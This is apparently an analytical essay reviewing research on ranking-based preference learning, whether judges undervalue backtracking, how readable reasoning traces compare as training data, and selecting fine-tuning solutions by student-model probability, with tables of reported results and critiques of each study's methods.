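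Zhao and colleagues give an example with three questions and three abilities, which I call here quick, niche and careful. The model cannot tell the questions apart, so it must use one ability for all of them. The total values are 2 for quick, 1 for niche and 2 − 2α + β for careful, where α and β are adjustable. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, careful totals 2.8. The individual values below are one way to reach these totals.

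| | Quick | Niche | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Value on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Value on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Careful is the best choice by a wide margin, but it never comes first on any question. It narrowly loses to quick twice and easily beats it once. A ranking counts each of these results as one win, whatever the margin, so training on the rankings selects quick.

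If careful's value on question 3 were 0.05 instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, but careful's total would fall to 1.95 and quick would then be the best choice. A learner that sees only rankings could not distinguish the two cases. This would not matter if the model could recognise each question, because perfect rankings would be enough for it to learn to use quick for the first two and niche for the third, for a total of 3. The loss arises because a limited model has to compromise between questions, and the rankings do not show how much value each compromise loses.

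### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only rankings. For each combination, some set of values makes the best model that training could have produced better than the actual one by a factor of at least the order of √n, where n is the number of abilities. The constant is unspecified, so the bound can't be calculated for a real model, but it doubles when the number of abilities quadruples. The result holds when there are far more questions than abilities or distinctions the model can make.

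The proof relies on the fact that rankings don't show how strong a preference is. It divides the questions into groups so thoroughly mixed that no routing the model can learn separates them well. Each group has a different top-ranked ability, but the remaining abilities are in the same order in every group. The algorithm chooses a model from these rankings. Among questions that this model treats alike, there must be a group whose top-ranked ability the model seldom uses. The proof then assigns almost all of the value to that ability for that group, and nearly equal values to all abilities for the other groups. These values fit the same rankings, so the algorithm could not have known them when it chose the model.

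This is a worst case, in which the values are chosen after the algorithm has made its choice so that it does badly. Real tasks need not be so unfavourable. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) includes a setting in which the theoretical worst-case loss has no upper limit but the measured loss was low. The data were limited to one study of people's preferences among four coffees and another of one model's ratings of six answers to a single question.

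The routing picture is also a simplification, because some of the compromises disappear if post-training can create new abilities or help a model distinguish questions it used to confuse. But compromises between questions do occur. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. They found that the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of prompts ended up higher than at the start.

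Another way to learn the strength of a preference is to collect repeated labels and use the judges' inconsistency. Under Bradley–Terry, a 55 per cent preference implies a small gap and a 73 per cent preference a larger one. Zhao and colleagues accept that this can make preference learning work if choices follow this formula, with values as the scores. But they prove that it fails under a closely related formula, in which the chance of choosing the first response is its value divided by the sum of both values. Responses worth 0.9 and 0.1 then produce the same 90 per cent preference as responses worth 0.009 and 0.001. Because the choices show only the ratio of the values and not the size of the difference, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

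It is hard to know which formula real judges follow, if any. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* points out that real comparisons may not fit a single hidden quality score. Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample to inferring how strong a preference is from how often judges express it. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the stakes are much higher in the medical case. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so this frequency usually can't be measured.

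In Zhao and colleagues' account, the voters are questions, so the problem would arise even with a single judge whose preferences were completely settled. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat people as the voters and study the losses that arise when users have different preferences.

### Do judges penalise backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues think that reasoning models are a real example of the careful ability. These models often backtrack: they stop, doubt a step and try again. The researchers had a model classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's responses to ten problems, and the vast majority corrected no error. But a model that cannot tell when it has made a mistake may do best to check often, even though a reader comparing two correct solutions may see only wasted words.

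To test this, the researchers took 50 questions each from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten responses to each question, then looked for two correct ones, one with backtracking and one without. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, served as the annotator in place of a person. It received either standard instructions, based on those OpenAI gave its contractors, or a short request to say which response was better.

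The main comparison paired the longest backtracking solution with the shortest direct one, so length could explain the result. A second comparison used the shortest solution of each kind. The table gives the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred each style.

| Solutions compared | Instructions | LiveBench: backtracking | LiveBench: direct | MATH: backtracking | MATH: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
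| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Standard | 41% | 52% | 22% | 78% |
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Short | 30% | 70% | 6% | 94% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 44% | 56% | 28% | 72% |
| Shortest of each | Short | 30% | 70% | 22% | 78% |

The model chose direct solutions more often in every row, and its preference was clear on MATH even when both solutions were the shortest available. On LiveBench with standard instructions, the lead of 52 to 41 per cent could easily be chance. The LiveBench percentages fit 27 judged pairs and no other number up to 50, which would make the lead 14 pairs to 11. The sample was presumably this small because many questions did not yield both kinds of correct solution. The instructions also affected the preference, so a developer could probably weaken it further by telling annotators not to penalise backtracking.

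A larger problem with applying these rates to training is that the experiment includes only pairs in which both solutions are correct. In the three-question example, this would mean comparing quick and careful only on the first two questions, where quick always wins, and leaving out the third, where careful has its advantage. An ordinary preference dataset also contains pairs in which only one solution is correct. Suppose judges always prefer the correct one, and the direct solution is never the only correct one. At the MATH rate of 22 per cent, backtracking would win most comparisons overall if it were the only correct solution in more than 36 per cent of pairs. At the LiveBench rate under standard instructions, about 11 per cent would be enough.

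The researchers also did not train a model on these preferences. They infer that such training would suppress backtracking and that this would reduce accuracy. The evidence for the second inference comes partly from a test with 25 problems, in which they corrupted a model's reasoning as it wrote. Inserting the word "not" every 100 tokens cut the accuracy of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from 40 to 28 per cent, while a model of the same size trained on R1's reasoning traces stayed at 56 per cent. The test does not show that backtracking explains this difference, because the second model had learned much else from those traces.

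The experiment therefore makes it plausible that judges undervalue backtracking when they see only correct solutions. It cannot show that human judges do, because language-model judges may favor tidy answers more than people do.

### Adding numbers to rankings

Developers can ask annotators for some of the preference strength that rankings omit. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that numerical scores can keep the loss below a fixed factor, however many candidates there are. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The result is for ordinary elections with a single winner, and Zhao and colleagues do not extend the proof to models that route questions to different abilities. Annotators could do something as simple as flagging especially bad responses or marking how much better the winner is.

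Coarser labels can also help. Suppose annotators in the three-question example call a tie unless one response is much better. Careful then ties with quick on the first two questions, ties with niche on the third, and wins its other comparisons. With half a point for each tie, it scores 4.5, ahead of quick with 3 and niche with 1.5. This works because the small differences here are unimportant. Coarser labels would also hide small differences that added up to something that mattered.

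For mathematics, an automatic check already provides numerical scores. If a response in the example counts as correct when its value is at least 0.9, careful scores 3 and quick scores 2, and reinforcement learning can find the better ability without any rankings. The theorem is a greater concern for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report, which have no such check.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of general chat responses. In one pair, the annotator valued replacing an error message with a full answer at 6.34. In another, both responses answered the question but one was slightly more informative, and the annotator valued the improvement at 0.13. The annotators reported that stating an amount took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better response.

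A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This is partly expected, since the first model had been trained on the quantity being tested. The researchers also report better results on Arena-Hard, a preference-based benchmark. The payments were hypothetical, and five people are few from which to build a common scale, though the researchers adjusted for how widely each person's amounts varied.

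An annotator might offer a few pence, or nothing, to get solution A instead of solution B. That offer would give a learner a more accurate record than a win for A, because it would show that the choice hardly mattered to the annotator. It would still measure only the solutions' value to a reader.

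## Experiments comparing what readers find clear with what trains a model

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured how clear readers found four kinds of reasoning trace and how well each kind worked as training material. The kind that readers rated least clear was the best training material for three of four student models. But the four kinds also differ in length and in how much of the work they spell out, so the result does not show that clarity is bad for training.

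### Four traces for the same question

The questions come from CoTemp QA, a dataset about overlapping events. A model receives a list of dated facts about a person and must work out, for instance, which other employers Stine Bosse had while she worked for TDC. Bhambri and colleagues used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing.

| Kind of trace | How it came about | Length for the Bosse question |
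|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | DeepSeek R1 wrote it while answering | about 270 words |
| Explanation | GPT-4o-mini wrote it afterwards, given the question, R1's trace and R1's answer | about 180 words |
| Summary | GPT-4o-mini condensed R1's trace to under 100 words | about 55 words |
| Rule-generated trace | A program filled in a fixed template | about 50 words |

R1's trace compares the dates of nine other employers with those of TDC, one at a time, and finds that two of them overlap. It then discusses for several sentences whether a question about "which employer" allows two answers. The rule-generated trace contains none of these comparisons. It has two sentences, one labelling the relation between the events as "during" and the other quoting the two relevant facts.

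### How readers rated them

The researchers recruited 100 people online and split them into four groups of 25. All groups saw the same five questions, but each group saw a different kind of trace. After each question, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about the trace. At the end, they rated how demanding the whole task had been, with lower scores meaning less demanding.

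| What readers rated | R1 trace | Explanation | Summary | Rule-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.29 | 4.45 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.27 | 4.55 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.28 | 4.54 | 4.84 |
| Saw why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.29 | 4.53 | 4.86 |
| Found no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.26 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| Found it consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.29 | 4.24 | 4.84 |
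| *Average of the six* | *3.40* | *4.28* | *4.48* | *4.77* |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.92 | 2.87 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.17 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.42 | 2.04 | 2.42 |

R1's traces ranked last on every measure. On balance, readers still mildly agreed that they could follow them, since the score of 3.4 is above the middle of the scale. R1's traces stood out mainly for how tiring people found them.

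The workload figures may be unreliable. The differences in mental demand between R1's traces and the summaries or explanations were not statistically significant, which is odd for gaps of more than 1.7 points. The paper also calls them all medians, although a median of whole-number ratings could not be 4.45.

The ratings for gaps are the most informative. Readers saw almost no gaps in a template that leaves out every comparison of dates, and more in R1's traces, which include those comparisons. This makes sense because readers have the facts on the same page and can easily see that 2002–2011 covers 2004–2006. A small language model may need to write the comparison out.

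### How the students did

Bhambri and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on each kind of trace, always followed by the correct answer, and scored only their final answers. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B (the number before the B gives the parameters in billions). The advantage was largest for the smallest model. The rule-generated traces, which readers had rated highest, led to lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations.

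R1's traces were the best for three of the four models, but not for Qwen3-8B. The ranking may depend on the student, or this one exception could be noise. The exception does rule out the idea that the least readable trace always trains best.

### Training on wrong traces

The rule-generated traces are a weak baseline. A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), compares them with two alternatives. Some student models trained on questions and answers without any trace. Others trained on deliberately incorrect traces, which used the same template but gave the wrong relation and irrelevant facts, followed by the correct answer. For the Bosse question, the incorrect trace cites a university job she started after leaving TDC.

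The paper adds two more datasets. MARCO contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI contains simple reasoning exercises. The table gives the share of final answers that are correct.

| Dataset | Student | No trace | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
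| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

On CoTemp, all three students did better with no trace than with the rule-generated one. A likely reason is that the template makes the student name the relation between the events before it answers, and the students chose the right label for only 39, 47 and 60 per cent of the questions. "During" is the right label for 65 per cent of the test questions, so if the scores count every question equally, a student that always wrote "during" would have beaten all three at this step. The template may train badly because of this step rather than because it is easy to read.

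Training on wrong traces worked better than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in four. On CoTemp, the two small students gained from wrong traces, while the larger Llama lost almost three points. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the layout of a trace and ignore its meaning, which would explain why wrong content in the right layout does so little harm. The students also didn't fully learn the wrong content. By the paper's own scoring, the two small models trained on wrong facts still cited the right ones for 57 and 74 per cent of CoTemp questions.

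A reader would reject these wrong traces immediately. Rejecting them would have been the right choice in four of the seven cases, but would have lowered accuracy in the other three.

### What the 28 per cent measures

The abstract of the companion paper reports that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28 per cent of test problems. On their project page, Bhambri and colleagues restate this as correct traces leading to correct answers only 28 per cent of the time. These are different claims. The abstract's wording fits the share of all problems on which both the trace and the answer were right, while the project page describes the chance that the answer is right when the trace is right.

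On bAbI, a student trained on correct traces got both the trace and the answer right on 22.6 per cent of the problems. This figure is low because the student wrote a correct trace for only about 24 per cent of them. When the trace was correct, the answer was also right about 95 per cent of the time.

The equivalent rates, calculated from the paper's error rates, were 48 per cent (Llama) and 57 per cent (Qwen) on CoTemp, and 5 per cent (Llama) and 7 per cent (Qwen) on MARCO. Neither these rates nor their average equals 28 per cent, so that figure is best read as a share of all problems. It is weak evidence of whether correct reasoning helps, because it falls whenever students write fewer correct traces, even if every correct trace leads to a correct answer.

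The same data contain better support for the researchers' point. On bAbI, answers that followed a wrong trace were right about 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as answers that followed a correct one. The researchers also ran a statistical test on the students trained on wrong traces and found no significant link between a correct trace and a correct answer. They conclude that the two are independent, which goes too far. A test can miss a weak link, and these students were trained on examples that always paired a wrong trace with a right answer.

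### Was it clarity or length?

In the main study, length could explain both results. Readers' ratings rise with each shorter kind of trace, from 3.40 for the longest to 4.77 for the shortest. Length may also help the student, because a model that writes 270 words before it answers does far more computation than one that writes 50.

The texts differ in content as well as length. R1's traces show the search through the employers, while the rule-generated traces give only its result, so a student that learns from R1 can pick up a procedure that works for new people and new dates. The texts also come from different sources (a strong reasoning model, a small general model and a program). The questions may differ too, because the researchers kept R1's traces only where R1 had answered correctly and took the rule-generated ones from a separate set.

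The comparison also covers only four kinds of trace, so the least clear would come out best one time in four even if clarity had nothing to do with training. The three student models that learned best from R1's traces are not three independent confirmations, because they all learned from the same texts. All of these results come from a single task, looking up overlapping dates, which is unusual because a reader can check the answer with almost no reasoning.

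The ratings also differ from the preference labels that developers collect, because each participant saw only one kind of trace and never chose between kinds. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and direct comparisons often disagree. More importantly, averaging the ratings for each kind of trace hides differences within a kind. R1 could write ten correct traces for the Bosse question, and the clearest might well be the best for training. Mei and colleagues found that better-rated solutions make more valuable examples, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

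A better experiment would vary one thing at a time. A single teacher could write four versions of each trace, with or without the comparisons of dates and in tidy or rambling prose, all of equal length. Copies of several students would train on each version, and the same readers would choose between pairs. If the tidy version with the comparisons trained a student as well as the rambling version with them, readers' preference for tidy prose would do no harm. Training on a version with meaningless filler in place of the comparisons would show how much of R1's advantage comes from length alone.

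*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) covers the training half of this design. The researchers reworded reasoning traces while trying to keep the information, then compared student models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on the original and reworded versions. They wanted to make the traces harder for competitors to learn from, but the same comparison would answer the question here if readers also chose between the two versions.

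Some evidence suggests that models can reason more clearly without losing accuracy. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted models to write self-contained steps with labels for goals, premises and partial results. The models were as accurate on mathematical problems as with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and users rated the result as more useful and easier to use. The study tested the models' own answers, not whether those answers help train another model, and users may have partly liked the interactive display that came with the steps. But unlike the rule-generated traces, these steps were clear without leaving out the work.

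Like people, weaker models can struggle with the traces of strong models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Traces from the best-performing models helped least. So the traces people find unclear may overlap with those that don't help other models more than the results with R1's traces suggest.

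### Can readers tell which steps matter?

Someone who ranks two traces has to judge which parts are useful. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school word problems and treated each sentence of the traces as a step.

To test whether a later step depended on an earlier one, the researchers deleted the earlier step, kept all the others, and had the model write the later step again. The model always picked its most probable next token, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change.

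They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a trace up to a highlighted step and asked which one of four earlier steps would change it if deleted, so guessing would score 25 per cent. As a hint, participants saw how the highlighted step would begin after the deletion.

Participants scored 29.0 per cent on average, with a best score of 48 per cent and a worst of 12. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often. Taking longer over a question did not help.

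Asking more people didn't solve the problem, because participants were often wrong even when they agreed. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of them chose the same step, but that step was right only 40 per cent of the time. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would have trusted many wrong judgements. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek's traces but only 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, which is below chance and suggests that something in Qwen's traces drew them towards the wrong steps.

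In one example of this difficulty, the problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the highlighted step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That step depends on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts to plan what it should find first. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that restates the 60 metres, but deleting that sentence has no effect, presumably because the model can still find the number in the problem.

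A reader would probably consider that sentence filler and prefer a trace without it, much as the simulated annotator preferred solutions without backtracking. If such sentences influence what the model writes next, people who rank traces by how purposeful each sentence looks could train the model to leave them out.

The experiment does not show whether that would lower accuracy. The deletion test shows that a step affects a later sentence, but not that it affects the answer. It can also miss important information that appears twice, as the 60 metres did. The problems were so easy that both models solved all of them, so many of the influential steps may have changed only how the model reached the same answer. A sentence that influences DeepSeek-R1's later reasoning also may not teach a student model anything. The experiment is good evidence that people misread how a model uses its trace, but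 only weak evidence that they would choose bad training data.

### What readers prefer and what they can check

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) looked for the qualities that explain why people prefer one response to another. They used existing human votes between models' responses to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and to 80 questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. Three language models scored the responses on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a sample of them. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the votes from the scores and calculated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

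Correctness, completeness and plausibility (whether a response sounds right, even if it isn't) were usually among the strongest predictors. Conciseness made a response more likely to win according to some judges' scores and less likely according to others'. Some results look like noise. For example, on MT-Bench, responses that agreed with the problem statement, according to the researchers' own scores, were less likely to win.

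Solutions A and B are both correct, so the choice between them depends on completeness, which favours B because it includes a check, and conciseness, which favours A. The votes also covered responses with mistakes, so the analysis cannot show how people choose between two correct solutions.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) came closer to that situation. GPT-5 solved problems in six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems for which all six led to the correct answer. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, each saw all six formats. In one part of the study, they looked for mistakes the researchers had inserted into some of the traces. The table also gives the share of people who preferred each format overall and its average rating, out of 5, for ease of understanding.

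| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Inserted errors located | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
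| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

More people preferred the format with a plan than any other, but they found plain steps easier to understand and much easier to check. The researchers treat this as a mismatch between preference and performance. The preference is weak, since 26 and 22 per cent of 50 people are 13 and 11 votes. There were also few false alarms, as the rates for plain steps and smaller problems would fit two in 26 traces and five in 24. The gap in locating errors, 95.5 against 57.1 per cent, is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers inserted errors into the factual questions for only two of the formats, so the rates don't all cover the same mix of problems.

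Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Chance-corrected agreement was only between 0.11 and 0.37. Agreement was lowest for the template format, even though it had the most explicit structure.

The trace that people find clearest can therefore differ from the one they prefer or the one in which they could find a mistake. Bhambri and colleagues asked people how well they could follow a trace, but did not ask them to catch errors. The rule-generated traces might have done less well on such a test. If a trace quotes only the two matching employers, the reader has to go back to the list to check whether the model overlooked a third.

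## Fine-tuning studies of which solutions suit a given model

The best solution to train on may depend on the student model, as one exception in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment suggested. If it does, readers who rank solutions without knowing the student cannot always get the order right. Several research groups have therefore used the probabilities that the student assigns to solutions before training to try to predict which ones will help it.

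The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token. If a model gives every token of a solution a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If the probability is one fifth, the perplexity is 5. Solution A may have the lower perplexity for one student and solution B for another. Calculating perplexity takes one pass through the text and requires no human readers or training.

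Perplexity doesn't measure whether a solution is correct. If researchers leave wrong solutions in the pool, solutions with lower perplexity may train a student better only because more of them are correct.

### Familiar wording

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on mathematics, common-sense questions and programming, with 1,000 training items per dataset (fewer for programming). In all ten comparisons, the model trained on GPT-4's solutions did better on its training task than the one trained on the human-written solutions that came with the dataset, though sometimes only slightly. On algebra problems, Mistral scored 18.5 per cent before training, 20.6 per cent after training on human solutions and 30.2 per cent after training on GPT-4's.

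The researchers proposed that a model learns more from wording to which it already assigns high probability, and that language models write alike, perhaps because they learned from overlapping text. Spelling out more steps does not seem to explain the benefit of GPT-4's solutions, because Mistral reached only 23.9 per cent when GPT-4 wrote longer, explicitly numbered ones. The table shows several versions of the algebra solutions, with perplexity measured on Mistral before training.

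| Training solutions | Average tokens | Perplexity | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 163 | 5.83 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 329 | 2.20 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 452 | 2.25 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, expanding the human solution in its own style | 484 | 2.62 | 22.3% |
| GPT-4, restating the human solution in new words | 267 | 3.51 | 31.0% |
| Mistral's own answers, minimally corrected by GPT-4 | 298 | 1.85 | 31.4% |

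(In the fourth row, "its own style" means the style of the human solution.)

The most direct test of the hypothesis used paraphrases. GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 wrote a solution and then reworded it, and the researchers put the lower-perplexity version of each pair in one set and the higher-perplexity version in another. Fine-tuning on the low-perplexity set gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. Mistral scored 30.3 per cent on algebra with the low-perplexity set and 23.1 with the high-perplexity set, while Llama's scores on common-sense questions were almost equal, at 65.5 and 65.4. The rewording was supposed to preserve meaning, so this is good evidence that wording matters. It is less clear that familiarity is the reason, because the high-perplexity set contained more of the rewordings, and rewording a calculation can make it clumsy or introduce mistakes.

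Another test used no stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and the researchers kept only rewrites whose final answers were correct. On the GSM8K school word problems, 74 per cent passed, and training on them gave 51.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.4 per cent for the full set of human solutions. On algebra, only 24 per cent passed, or about 240 rewrites. Training on these gave 19.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.4 per cent for the human solutions to the same problems. The gain is small, but correctness cannot explain it, since both sets had the right final answers.

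Other cases in the same data go against the hypothesis, so familiarity is at most one of several influences. The step-by-step solutions were almost as familiar to Mistral as the direct ones, yet training on them gave accuracy six points lower. The restated human solutions were much less familiar, with a perplexity of 3.51, yet training on them worked as well as training on any other set. Low perplexity can also reflect padding rather than a familiar style, because a long solution that repeats itself is easy to predict.

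Ren and colleagues don't describe checking GPT-4's mathematical answers for mistakes. Mistakes would normally put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, so they probably don't explain its lead over people, but they could explain some of the differences between GPT-4's own versions.

Reasoning that is familiar to a model can still be bad. On the common-sense questions, Mistral did worse after training on its own correct answers (58.6 per cent) than after training on human explanations (68.0 per cent). The researchers read Mistral's own answers and found that many had reached the right choice without sound reasoning.

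### Choosing the most probable solution

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) turned the idea into a selection rule called GRAPE. For each prompt, GRAPE gathers responses from several models, measures the probability the student assigns to each, and keeps the most probable for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the student. Later studies implement the score as an average per token. This matters when choosing between solutions like A and B, because a total probability shrinks with every extra token and would nearly always favour the shorter one.

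In a controlled test, six models answered about 80,000 prompts on mathematics, logic and programming, and the researchers filtered the responses by their final answers. The table shows the student models' average scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Student | Original dataset | Strongest teacher only | Three times as many random responses | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
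| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Every student did better when trained on GRAPE's selection than on responses from the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B. The table doesn't compare GRAPE with a random selection of the same size from the same pool, which would be the most useful comparison. Qwen's average on the original dataset may also be too low. It includes two scores on a theorem benchmark that are identical to those of the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error.

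A second test did include a random selection of equal size. It used 350,400 prompts from the training data of two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, each with at least two responses. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 after training on the most probable responses, 32.8 on random ones and 30.8 on the least probable. The order was the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But the benchmarks covered chat and general knowledge as well as reasoning. The researchers also did not filter the responses for correctness, so GRAPE's gains may come partly from selecting more correct answers.

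Taken to its limit, following the rule would mean training a model on its own solutions, which it presumably finds the most probable. Zhang, Dai and Peng came close to this by fine-tuning a model on a teacher's solutions, having it write new ones, and training a fresh copy on those. Mistral trained this way scored 15.9 per cent on MATH, compared with 18.2 per cent for a copy trained directly on the teacher's solutions. A solution can therefore be too close to what the student would have written anyway. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to a loss of variety.

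### When the most probable solution is the wrong choice

GRAPE had problems with long reasoning traces. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) used only traces with correct final answers, so correctness cannot explain its results. It first divided each teacher's traces into three equal groups by their probability under the student model. With traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the student's score rose from 35.3 per cent to 38.2 after training on the most probable third, and fell to 32.0 after training on the least probable third.

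The rule of choosing the traces a student model finds most probable failed when the traces came from different teachers. Of three teachers, Qwen3-32B wrote the traces to which the students assigned the highest probability, yet students learned least from them and most from those of QwQ-32B. When the researchers pooled the traces and chose one for each problem, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 63.2 per cent after training on the most probable traces and 65.1 per cent after training on random ones. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the most probable traces gave a score only half a point higher than random ones.

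They think this happens because the score measures how smoothly a whole document reads. After thousands of tokens in one style, the next sentence in that style is easy to predict, whether or not it contains a useful step. They therefore scored each step using only the question and a few preceding steps as context, then averaged the scores. Choosing traces by this local score raised the larger student to 72.6 per cent and the smaller one to 44.0 per cent, compared with 41.2 for the smaller one under GRAPE's rule. When they included half or more of the preceding steps, the score again ranked the worst teacher first.

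They also argue that students recombine familiar steps rather than reuse whole solutions. As evidence, they compared numerical representations of test solutions with the training data. The average similarity was 0.935 between a test step and its nearest training step, and 0.760 between a test solution and its nearest whole trace. This is weaker support than it seems, because steps are shorter and far more numerous than traces, which makes a close match easier to find whether or not students recombine steps.

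The length of training matters too. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two teachers solve about 12,000 mathematical problems and trained students on either the more or the less probable solutions. After one pass through the data, students of every size did better on nearly every benchmark when trained on the more probable solutions. After five passes, this was still true on nine of ten benchmarks for the student with 1.5 billion parameters and on all ten for the one with 3 billion. But the two largest students now did better on most benchmarks when trained on the less probable solutions, with the 7-billion-parameter student doing better on six of ten and the 8-billion one on nine of ten.

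The researchers conclude that large students can learn from unfamiliar material if they train for long enough, while small ones fall into repetition. That fits the results, but the students differed in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model specialises in mathematics, and the largest belongs to a newer generation than the two smallest. The paper describes no filter for wrong solutions, and such solutions would presumably hurt small students most. Each score also comes from the best of up to 20 checkpoints, selected on the benchmark itself, and many of the margins are small. For example, the largest student scored 93.0 per cent on MATH with improbable solutions and 92.0 per cent with probable ones.

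With only two teachers, choosing solutions by probability may also mean choosing a teacher. The main students were all Qwen models, and the teachers were a Qwen model and Google's Gemma. The Qwen teacher's solutions were probably closer to what the students would write themselves, so the experiment may partly show that Gemma was the better teacher for students able to follow its solutions.

### Eleven teachers and five students

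Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 reasoning models, the teachers, write traces for the same 5,000 mathematical problems, three times each. They then trained five student models on each teacher's traces and averaged the scores over the three runs. The table shows the results for six of the teachers, alongside each teacher's own score on the same four competition-style benchmarks.

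| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 15.2 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 28.2 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 27.1 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 26.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 74.6 |
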